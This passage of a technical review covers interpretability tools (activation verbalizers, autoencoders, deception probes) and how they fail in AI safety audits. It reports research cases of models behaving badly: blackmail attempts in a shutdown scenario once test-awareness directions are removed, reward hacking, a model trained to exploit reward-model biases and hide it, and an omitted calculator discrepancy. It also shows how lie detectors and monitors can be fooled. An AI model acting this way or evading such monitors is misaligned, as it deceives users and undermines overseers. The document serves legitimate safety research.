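The distributive law of logic gave Sutter and colleagues a test with a known answer. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and so does at least one of the others. One algorithm checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", then answers "yes" if either holds. The other checks "middle" and "first or last", then answers "yes" if both hold. The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm in its second layer, then tried to align both algorithms with both networks:

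| Algorithm in the network | Linear map, right algorithm | Linear map, wrong algorithm | Nonlinear map, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First and middle" or "middle and last" | About 100% | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| "Middle" and "first or last" | About 100% | About 65% | 100% |

The researchers could tell the algorithms apart with the linear map but not with the nonlinear one. This favors linear maps for networks that store their variables linearly, as the researchers had trained these to do. A linear map may miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. If a nonlinear map then succeeds, an auditor can't easily tell whether the map found the variable in the network or computed it itself.

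New inputs help only if they lack whatever the map could have memorized. New names were enough to expose the alignment with a random Pythia model. But in the task with two pairs, every item is a fresh list of random numbers, so the test inputs are always new, and the most flexible map still reached over 80% on a random network. It had presumably learned something about comparing items that carried over to new ones. New inputs don't rule out parasite features either. In another experiment on Llama, a map made a review's topic (food or entertainment) control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. It worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, making the intended label about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

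Running the same map on a random network would reveal the problem with that 80% score and with the perfect scores on Pythia. It probably wouldn't detect parasite features, because they depend on directions that exist only after training. A random network wouldn't be expected to have a direction that makes verbs plural, so the trained network would score higher even though the proposed feature is false.

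Because of parasite features, an auditor needs a control that keeps the trained network and changes the algorithm, as the test with other amounts did. The auditor can train the same map, on the same data, to match an algorithm that the network can't plausibly use. If the map does about as well as it did with the proposed algorithm, the original result is little evidence that the network uses the proposed one. This control resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, which Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already adapted to causal abstraction in 2024.

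Researchers need a theory of how networks store variables to decide which maps to allow, because these controls don't settle that choice. If each variable has its own neurons, no rotation is necessary. If variables lie along arbitrary directions, a rotation is the natural choice. If they can take any form, the theorem applies and a perfect alignment is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear theory for the language models they tested, because the linear map's score followed the model's own progress. They admit they can't justify this formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may also have learned some of the task.

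Choosing the theory before the search at least makes the claim precise. It says that if the network stores this variable linearly, the variable lies along this direction. Showing that the network does store it linearly requires separate evidence. Researchers can also test a direction on something its training did not reward, as they did with the Othello probe. For instance, if a map's "carry" direction was learned from swaps that change the sum, an auditor could ask the model whether the addition involves a carry and check whether the same swap changes that answer too.

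## Language models trained to describe activations

Verbalizers, the language models that describe activations in words, can express things that no single token or probe label covers, such as a plan for the next line of a poem. They also have billions of parameters and contain a great deal of information about the world before they receive any activations, so they can add more structure of their own than the other methods discussed so far.

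### What each design trains

Patchscopes and SelfIE train no parameters when the verbalizer is a copy of the target (the model under study). The researcher takes an activation from the target and inserts it into a second run of the model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The model's completion is the description.

LatentQA fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Researchers know the right answers because they control the target's prompt. For example, if they tell the target to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, they know what the verbalizer should say the target will talk about. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) extends this to several kinds of training task, so that the resulting "oracle" can respond to any question a researcher types.

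Training raises scores substantially. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares these four methods on Qwen3 4B, using questions about the facts and topics in short texts, and scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer. The trained methods, LatentQA and the activation oracle, scored 0.235 and 0.198, while the untrained ones, Patchscopes and SelfIE, scored about 0.065 each. Part of the gap may come from style, since training also teaches a verbalizer to answer briefly, as the reference answers do.

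LatentQA and activation oracles can only learn from activations about which researchers already know something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by adding a second model. In their natural language autoencoder (NLA), the verbalizer $V$ writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and a reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training makes the result as close as possible to the original:

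$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\big[\|h-R(z)\|^2\big]$$

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into something close to $h$. The reconstructor learns at the same time from the same descriptions, by regression.

Both models start as copies of the target, and at first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle layer's activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both models on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and describes what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce this description from the target's activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the description. Opus sees only the text, so the verbalizer first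 learns from another model's guesses about the target's internal state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm-up, NLAs typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Joint training raised this to between 60% and 80% for the evaluated NLAs. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

The descriptions also became more informative, as measured by five tests on three Claude models. Some gains were small. On a test about properties of a text, accuracy rose from 83% to 86% for the largest model. The writing got worse during training, and the share of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore show that an NLA is improving, but not that it reads anything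 beyond the text.

### Recovering the text instead of reading the model

Given an activation from the prompt about Dallas, a verbalizer might write "the model is thinking about Texas" without having read Texas from the activation. Like a large probe, it could recover the word "Dallas" and infer the state on its own. Critics call the first step, recovering the prompt's text from the activation, text inversion.

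An activation depends on the text $x$ and on the target's weights $\theta$:

$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last activation identifies the whole text, so it always holds enough information for text inversion. A verbalizer that relies on text inversion gives answers that depend only on $x$, which the auditor already has. To find out whether the verbalizer reads anything about the model, the auditor has to look for answers that depend on $\theta$.

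The NLA objective does not rule out text inversion. If the verbalizer copied out the whole text, the reconstructor could run the target's own early layers on it and rebuild the activation exactly. The verbalizer can't do this because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that descriptions sometimes quote sentences word for word. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, which describes a similar method that Chalnev developed independently, reports that the outputs are usually guesses about the surrounding text.

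In another experiment, they fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions and compared them with models that had first been trained only on text inversion, which means reproducing up to 50 tokens preceding an activation. The text-inversion models were often as good and took less compute to train. On one test, though, some of them output attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the question.

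### Baselines that never see an activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the obvious check, which is to give the verbalizer's base model the text and the question but no activation. They used six sets of questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

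| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

The Patchscopes scores are also generous, because the method gets many attempts at each answer. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer and counted the method as correct if any output contained the answer. When they took activations from layer 15 of Llama and inserted them at only one layer, the average score fell below 10%. Patchscopes has no trained parameters here, but its reported accuracy depends on a search over layers.

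They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from layer 15's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. Compared with LatentQA at the same layer, this inversion method did better on countries' currencies (82% against 78%) and much better on the countries that foods come from (59% against 30%). It did worse on athletes' sports (76% against 83%) and positions (58% against 68%), although they write that inversion always did better in this comparison.

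These results show that the benchmark doesn't distinguish text inversion from reading the model, since either would give a good score. They don't establish that LatentQA works by text inversion.

To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies. The verbalizer had not seen the biographies, so it could learn a person's country or favorite food only from the target. In the first dataset the facts fit the person's name, as when someone with a typically Japanese name comes from Japan. The second shuffled the facts among the people, and the third used made-up names and made-up facts. These are the accuracies for country of origin with Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

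| Dataset | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 36 | 17 | 72 |
| Shuffled facts | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Made-up names and facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LatentQA's 72% would have looked like a success without the other two rows. On shuffled facts, the verbalizers' answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the verbalizers were mostly guessing from the names.

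The zeros are harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the answers. A model that has learned someone's favorite food may retrieve it only when the text requires it. In a follow-up with 200 made-up people and at most ten possible values for each fact, a linear probe on the activations was only 18% to 38% accurate.

The follow-up also tested verbalizers that had themselves been trained on the biographies. When the target had been trained on them too, LatentQA averaged 24% over the six attributes and Patchscopes 35%. When the target had learned none of the facts, the averages were 27% and 37%. Guessing explains part of these scores, since there were few possible answers. But the verbalizers did no worse when the target lacked the facts, which is strong evidence that their answers came from their own training.

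### Activation oracles on tasks that the text can't solve

Activation oracles have had more varied training than LatentQA, so they might do better. Jakkli and colleagues tested the public oracles for Qwen 3 in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), with more detail in a blog post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They had reason to suspect text inversion, because 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples ask the oracle to identify words just before or after the activation's position.

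They designed three tasks in which nearby words would not help:

- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. When it read only the tokens that open the target's reply, it gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.
- It had to tell whether the target had changed its answer to please the user, from reasoning that never mentioned the user. Its AUROC was 0.60 when it read the whole response, on 20 examples.
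- It had to notice that a problem lacked information. The researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fit both a complete and an incomplete version of the same problem. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 cases.

The third test comes closest to holding the text fixed, because the oracle received activations only for words that both versions shared. But it assumes that the target's activations at those words encoded the missing information. If they didn't, the oracle could not have detected it. A probe that could tell the two versions apart on new problems would settle this. The researchers trained a probe for the second test, and it reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so that figure may reflect memorization.

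In a fourth task, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. That fell to about 5% after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning to give the target a different reason to stop, but kept the words the same at the point where the activations were read. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before that point.

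The oracle's failures were also hard to recognize. In one set of tests, about half of its answers were too vague to be useful, and more specific answers were often wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that oracles' answers don't show how certain the oracles are, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

The oracles did pass one test in which the text was little help. Jakkli and colleagues steered the target toward talking like a pirate, but so slightly that its output barely changed. A language model reading the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. This suggests that oracles can detect a strong, simple concept added to an activation, even though they failed to find subtler states.

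In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the oracles' training data, gave them activations from more layers and improved how they receive those activations. They report only marginal gains in capability, though the oracles became easier to use.

### Does it help to be the same model?

Equally knowledgeable models can't all describe a target's activations by default, although they should be able to if verbalizers relied only on the text and their own knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a LatentQA verbalizer based on Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% for one based on Llama. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) similarly reports that models generally explain themselves better than other models explain them.

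This shows that verbalizers depend on the activation, but it doesn't rule out text inversion. A copy of the target already uses the target's coordinates, so it also has an advantage at recovering the text. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains an adapter, a small network that converts one model's activations into inputs another model can read. With an adapter, Qwen3 4B described Llama 3.1 8B's activations almost as well as Llama did, scoring 0.274 against 0.286. Much of the advantage of using the same model may therefore come from not needing a translation.

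An oracle can even perform worse if it is too similar to its target model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles fine-tuned on a particular concept became worse at naming that concept in activations, although an ordinary oracle could still find it there. An auditor who builds an oracle from a suspect model could therefore miss what the model learned in its latest training.

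### One prompt, three secret words

The most convincing reply to the text-inversion objection is an experiment that keeps the text fixed and changes the network. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used four open models with available NLAs, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They fine-tuned three copies of each model to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") but never say it, then applied the original verbalizers without retraining them.

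Across the 12 models, the verbalizer named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Four of the prompts asked for the secret without containing any of the secret words, so all three copies of a model received the same text. On that text, the verbalizer named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

Text inversion can't explain this, because the same text would have to produce three different answers. Information already in the verbalizer can't explain it either, because the verbalizer was never given the secrets. Part of the description must therefore depend on the target model's weights.

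This result is easier to achieve than it may sound, because "moon" is a common word that the verbalizer had already learned, and fine-tuning had made the target likely to represent it throughout the conversation. The made-up facts in Li and colleagues' experiment had neither advantage. The two results are compatible if verbalizers can recognize a familiar concept in an unexpected place but can't report a fact they have no words for.

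Comparing copies also matters because some words come up regardless of the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. For most secret words, the verbalizer rarely mentioned the word when describing models with other secrets. But for Qwen 2.5 7B, it mentioned "book" in 40% of such descriptions. A high success rate for "book" would therefore mean little, and counting only correct mentions would have hidden this.

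### How a reconstructor can reward invented detail

An NLA can read real information and still describe it falsely. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an NLA describes a text about Korean historical records as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text never names.

Joint training can encourage such inventions. Suppose an activation consists of a topic, which the verbalizer can describe exactly, and a number $s$, which it can't put into words and which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If the description gives only the topic, the reconstructor's best estimate of $s$ is 0, which leaves a squared error of 1. But the verbalizer could name King Sejong whenever $s$ is 1 and King Taejong whenever it is −1, even if neither king appears in the text. Because the reconstructor is trained at the same time, it can learn which value each name stands for. The error then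 falls to zero, which raises the verbalizer's reward.

Suppose instead that the researchers train the reconstructor first and then freeze it. It treats the name as a name and adds some amount $c$ of a direction for that king, which the activation lacks. The error becomes

$$1 + c^2,$$

which is worse than leaving the king out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against a code that depends on wording or order. But a code could also use invented details, such as the name of a king, which would survive all three changes. A more direct test would replace each invented detail with an equally plausible one and check whether the reconstruction gets worse.

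One of their results hints at a problem of this kind. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, which removes contradictory claims, made the reconstructions substantially worse. They attribute this to lost information, which may be right. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so some of that information came from statements an auditor should not take literally.

Other results suggest that joint training isn't the main cause of the false claims. The share of false claims stayed flat during training, but it should have grown if joint training were the main cause. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

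False claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. This suggests another incentive, which is to invent details that express a real theme efficiently. For example, the name of a particular Korean chronicle may convey "Korean court history" more precisely than a vague but true phrase would. Freezing the reconstructor would not remove this incentive, because the name is useful for its ordinary meaning.

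Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to trust claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Thematic claims and recurring claims were more often true when checked against the text. Repetition would not guard against a constant bias, such as the verbalizer's tendency to mention books. The checks also cover only claims about the text, because nobody has known answers against which to check claims about what the model is thinking.

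Training a verbalizer to be more truthful has the same limit. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes preference training, which teaches a verbalizer to favor the better of two outputs. A judge model scores each output by whether it supports correct answers about the gist and a detail of the source text. The paper also measures how many of the names and numbers in an output appear in the source. This training discourages invented details, but a verbalizer that copied out the source text would get a perfect score, so the reward also favors text inversion.

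### The oracle lens

The oracle lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a reconstructor frozen in advance. The researchers first train it to turn a phrase into the direction that the template lens would assign to that phrase. Only then do they train a second model, the oracle, to read an activation and propose a list of short phrases. The reconstruction $\hat h$ must be a sum of the phrases' directions $r(p_k)$ with no negative weights:

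$$\hat h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, r(p_k), \qquad a_k \ge 0$$

The oracle can't develop a private code with the reconstructor, because the reconstructor no longer changes. The weights also provide a check on each phrase, because a phrase gets a weight of zero if its direction doesn't help the reconstruction. A list of phrases is harder to read than an NLA's paragraphs, but an auditor can see which phrases matter to the reconstruction.

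For Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explains 31% of the whitened variance in activations from new transcripts. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, which stops a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. This means the figure can't be compared directly with the 60% to 80% for NLAs, but the researchers say that the oracle lens reconstructs activations much less accurately. They suggest that it may pick up only what the model could readily put into words, while an NLA is meant to reconstruct everything.

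At most positions, the phrases look like upcoming text, but at punctuation and line breaks they often read like a comment on the situation. In one test scenario, an email announces that an AI system is due to be wiped. At the email's timestamp, the oracle produced "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", while the target's continuation was "2 hours ago". The oracle's phrase must have had a direction that fit the activation, but the word "deletion" alone might account for most of the fit. Comparing it with a phrase about someone else's deletion would show whether the activation encodes the first-person part.

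The researchers suspect that the oracle lens produces fewer false claims than an NLA, and the argument about frozen reconstructors supports this. Testing it would require counting them for both methods on the same activations. The Haiku oracle isn't public, so outside comparisons have to use other versions. For example, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares a public oracle for Qwen3.6 27B with other lenses at a single layer.

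### Controls for verbalizers

Random labels are of little use for a method that writes free text, and a random network's activations still reveal the words that went in. The controls that suit verbalizers change what the verbalizer can know:

| Control | How it works | What a good result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only input | The same base model gets the text and the question, but no activation | The text and general knowledge are enough |
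| No activation | The trained verbalizer gets only the question | The wording of the question, or the verbalizer's training, suggests the answer |
| Swapped activations | The verbalizer reads the same words from a different network or a different context | The answer depends only on the nearby words |
| Absent facts | The target learns something that neither the text nor the verbalizer's training contains | The verbalizer supplied the fact itself |

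For a fair comparison, the text-only baseline needs all of the preceding text, because an activation can carry information from any of it. In the task about abandoned reasoning, a language model given only the words at the point where the activation was read got none of 181 cases right. When it was also given the user's prompt, it got 51 right.

Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle about topics that Qwen 3 is trained to avoid, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In the control without activations, the oracle sometimes gave more information than it did with real ones. Its training had apparently loosened the restrictions it inherited from Qwen, so its answers were not evidence that the target was hiding anything at that moment.

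A description that passes all four controls contains information from the target, but the target might not use that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing descriptions. When a Claude model was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced mentions of rabbits in the description with mentions of mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the activation. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The added vector might have just promoted the word "mouse", regardless of what the model had planned. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

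## What fitted readings can support in a safety audit

An auditor using a fitted method might write "this detector flags deceptive answers" or "the model represents this answer as deceptive". These claims need different evidence. To support the first, the auditor only has to show that the detector sorts new answers correctly, whatever cue it relies on. The second can be false even if every flag is correct, because the detector may have learned to recognize something that merely accompanies deception.

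### Deception probes in a new setting

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published several linear probes for deception. For one of them, they placed the same scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, and trained the probe on the activations to tell the two cases apart. The statements are the same in both classes, so the training data contains no contrast between a truth and a lie, and the probe learns to recognize the effect of the instruction. They trained a second probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. A third is the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Are you being deceptive?"

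In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested these probes and several others on models playing a character. They gave three models system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked questions on which the character is wrong. For comparison, they also collected the models' answers as a helpful assistant. Half of the 8,916 answers came from 15 characters and half from the assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an assistant.

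In the first version of the test, every lie follows a character prompt and every true answer follows the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting which prompt was used. In the second version, both answers follow the character prompt.

They also built three tests in which something that normally goes with truth goes with falsehood:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
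- Belief: the model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell it to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The false answer, "[11]", obeys the instruction and the true answer, "(13)", doesn't.

These are the AUROC scores on Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank lies as more honest than true answers:

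| Probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| DolusChat (paired answers to one prompt) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
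| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions falls below chance once the prompt no longer reveals the answer. This happens even though the researchers helped it by choosing its layer based on performance on a separate set of deceptive role-play, because the usual rule would have picked a very early layer. DolusChat, which other researchers trained on true and false replies to the same prompt, hardly changes. But it fails the compliance test almost completely, so it seems to score obedience as honesty.

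A control task wouldn't have caught this, because the probes had learned a real regularity that happened to hold in their training data.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe in the last row themselves, using simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In a third of the examples, the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, and the training data include both the obedient false answer and the disobedient true one. The probe's perfect scores on the three special tests are unsurprising, since the researchers designed its training data to pass them. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the characters and most of the questions were not in the training data. But that test still has the same form as the training examples with the system prompt, since it pairs a prompt that favors falsehood with both a false answer and a true one.

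There are probably other shortcuts that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three special tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

That failure also depends on the definition of a lie. If a model playing a flat-earther has to say that the Earth is round, the statement contradicts the character's view, so "yes, I lied" is a sensible answer in character. The probe might read the model correctly and still be bad at detecting false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because a false answer can mislead users whatever the model's internal reason for giving it. That is a good reason to want a detector of false statements, but a model that plays a role on request isn't necessarily representing its answers as deceptive.

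### When a detector may learn freely

There is no reason to limit a detector's parameter count if it works on new cases. A nonlinear probe that does much of the computation itself is no worse as a detector. But the new cases have to differ from the training data in the ways that deployment will, and the results above show how much a change of prompt can matter.

AUROC isn't enough to judge a detector, because it doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector will raise at the threshold in use. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 95% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it will flag 95 lies and 999 honest answers, so fewer than one flag in ten will be right. That could be fine if each flag sends the answer to a careful reviewer, but not if each flag shuts down the user's session.

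The detector should also beat a monitor that sees only the text. The questions about flat-earthers and medieval physicians are a poor test of this because their answers are well known, so a competent language model could grade the responses without seeing any activations. A probe would add more where the text doesn't reveal the lie, such as when a model misreports what it did or why. Testing the probe on such cases requires knowing the truth from another source, such as a log of the model's actions.

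An NLA also takes much more computation than a linear probe, since it writes about 500 tokens per activation while the probe needs one multiplication. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run NLAs on every token of a production training run, and impractical even for a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They use NLAs to investigate particular transcripts, and those investigations involve claims about what the model represents.

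### A correct answer that looked deceptive

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. In one case, the model was given an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A detector of false statements shouldn't flag this answer, because 491 is correct. If anything was deceptive, it was leaving out the calculator's result.

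The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how SAE features contribute to an output, supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

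*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the Jacobian lens to a similar case. The word "hiding" appears at the tool call, before the wrong result comes back, and "secret" appears just after the result. But both words may simply reflect the system prompt, which described tool outputs as hidden from the user. One could test this by keeping the prompt and having the calculator return the correct result, 491. If "secret" still appeared, the word would not be evidence that the model regarded its own answer as deceptive.

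In another case from the audit, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. In one example, the user writes about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. The word "vodka" was probably not the cue, because the NLA mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with a reply in the original language, and later found such examples in the data. The NLA didn't have to be reliable for this, because the researchers could check their hypothesis against the training data.

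### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Auditors rely on models behaving in tests as they would in real use, so they want to know when a model suspects a test without saying so. The researchers had no training file to check for this, so they asked whether their measurements moved in the expected direction when they made a situation look more or less like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model under evaluation never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff programming with Claude, both about designing evaluations.

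The rule makes small error rates look large. If one description in 1,000 wrongly suggested a test, and the errors were independent, then

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049,$$

so about 5% of transcripts would count as aware for no good reason. Comparing evaluations with ordinary use mostly corrects for this, but the percentages aren't estimates of how often the model believes it is being tested. The paper itself advises reading them only as a relative measure.

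*Verbalizable Representations* uses a simpler score from the Jacobian lens. The score is the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" minus its average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". The researchers computed it at the start of each of the model's turns in transcripts of automated audits of Opus 4.6. The NLA had flagged 198 of about 94,000 such positions as showing unspoken awareness. The score separated these from 594 unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

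This is fairly good agreement, but the score couldn't replace the NLA. A threshold that caught two-thirds of the positions the NLA flagged might also catch about 15% of the rest, which would be typical for an AUC of this size. Over the whole set, it would catch roughly 130 of the NLA's positions and 14,000 others.

The agreement also doesn't show that either method is right. Both read activations that contain a record of the text, and the text of an artificial scenario may look artificial to any reader. The paper notes that "fictional" could also come up in a real conversation about novels. A text-only baseline would help. A language model could rate how much each transcript looks like a test, and auditors could then check whether the lens score still predicts the NLA's flags among transcripts that look equally artificial.

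Both papers then changed the situation in the same two ways:

| Change | NLA | Jacobian-lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering toward or away from "this is a test" (six evaluations) | Moved as expected on all six | Moved as expected on all six |
| Rewriting prompts to look like real use (11 evaluations) | Equal or lower on all 11, with several differences within noise | Lower on all 11, significantly on eight |

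To steer the model, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting activations for a control prompt from activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested, then added or removed that direction. The NLA's measurements rose even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. But because the researchers had added the direction themselves, the result shows that both methods can detect it, not that it was present without steering.

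The rewritten prompts are closer to natural conditions. For instance, one chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. But rewriting changes the text as well as whatever the model believes about it, so a method that only recovered the text would also pass.

The lens score distinguished evaluations from real use less clearly. Twelve of the 16 evaluations scored higher than internal programming sessions, and only ten scored higher than internal conversations on Claude.ai.

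The best evidence that awareness of being tested affects behavior comes from an intervention on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers edited the model's activations to remove the Jacobian lens's directions for about 30 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model then said it was in a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

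An auditor can conclude from this that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior in the scenario depended partly on something those directions carry. The model still declined to blackmail in most runs and gave ethical reasons, so suspicion of a test wasn't the only restraint. But the comparison was with an unaltered model. Removing the directions for 30 unrelated words would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model in general.

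### Eighteen claims with answers from one method

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so Anthropic has also tried giving interpretability tools to an auditing agent. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, the agent investigated six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and assessed 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. It could request a reading at any token from an NLA, an SAE or the Jacobian lens, depending on the condition. The lens returned its top 25 words at one layer. A language model scored each assessment out of ten, half for the answer and half for the evidence.

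The agent did about as well with the Jacobian lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts, including the ones about the calculator and the blackmail scenario. It did much worse on the other two:

| Transcript | Jacobian lens | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the system prompt rewards even numbers, the user asks for an odd one, and the model says 42 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| Language switching: the reply in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 |

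The agent lost marks on two answers. In the reward-hacking transcript, one claim was about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being evaluated. The lens returned words such as "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. In the language-switching transcript, the agent found no Russian words before "vodka" and answered that the model hadn't yet represented the user as Russian.

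The correct answers, though, came from the NLA study. Suppose the NLA is right about 80% of yes-or-no claims and another method is right about 90%, with independent errors. If the NLA's answers serve as the truth, the NLA scores 100%. The better method agrees with it only when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores

$$0.9\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 0.74.$$

The choice of questions also favors the NLA. The 18 claims are things researchers noticed while reading NLA descriptions, so the questions leave out anything the NLA missed and the Jacobian lens would have shown. Half the marks are for evidence, which gives a tool that returns a full sentence about a hidden goal an advantage over one that returns a list of words.

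The champagne experiment provides some outside evidence for the Russian transcript. It shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka", which fits the NLA's reading. But the model could have picked up other cues later in the message, so the experiment doesn't settle what the model represented at the early positions where the lens found nothing. The low scores therefore show that the Jacobian lens didn't reproduce the NLA's reading. The high scores on the other four transcripts are more informative, because the lens wasn't used to choose the answers.

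### A hidden objective that researchers planted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test where they knew the correct answer, because other researchers had trained the behavior into the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which lists 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias is giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal it.

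An auditing agent had to find the root cause. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, and not merely that it liked chocolate. The agent had access to different tools in different runs:

- With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, it could find the root cause without seeing any training data.
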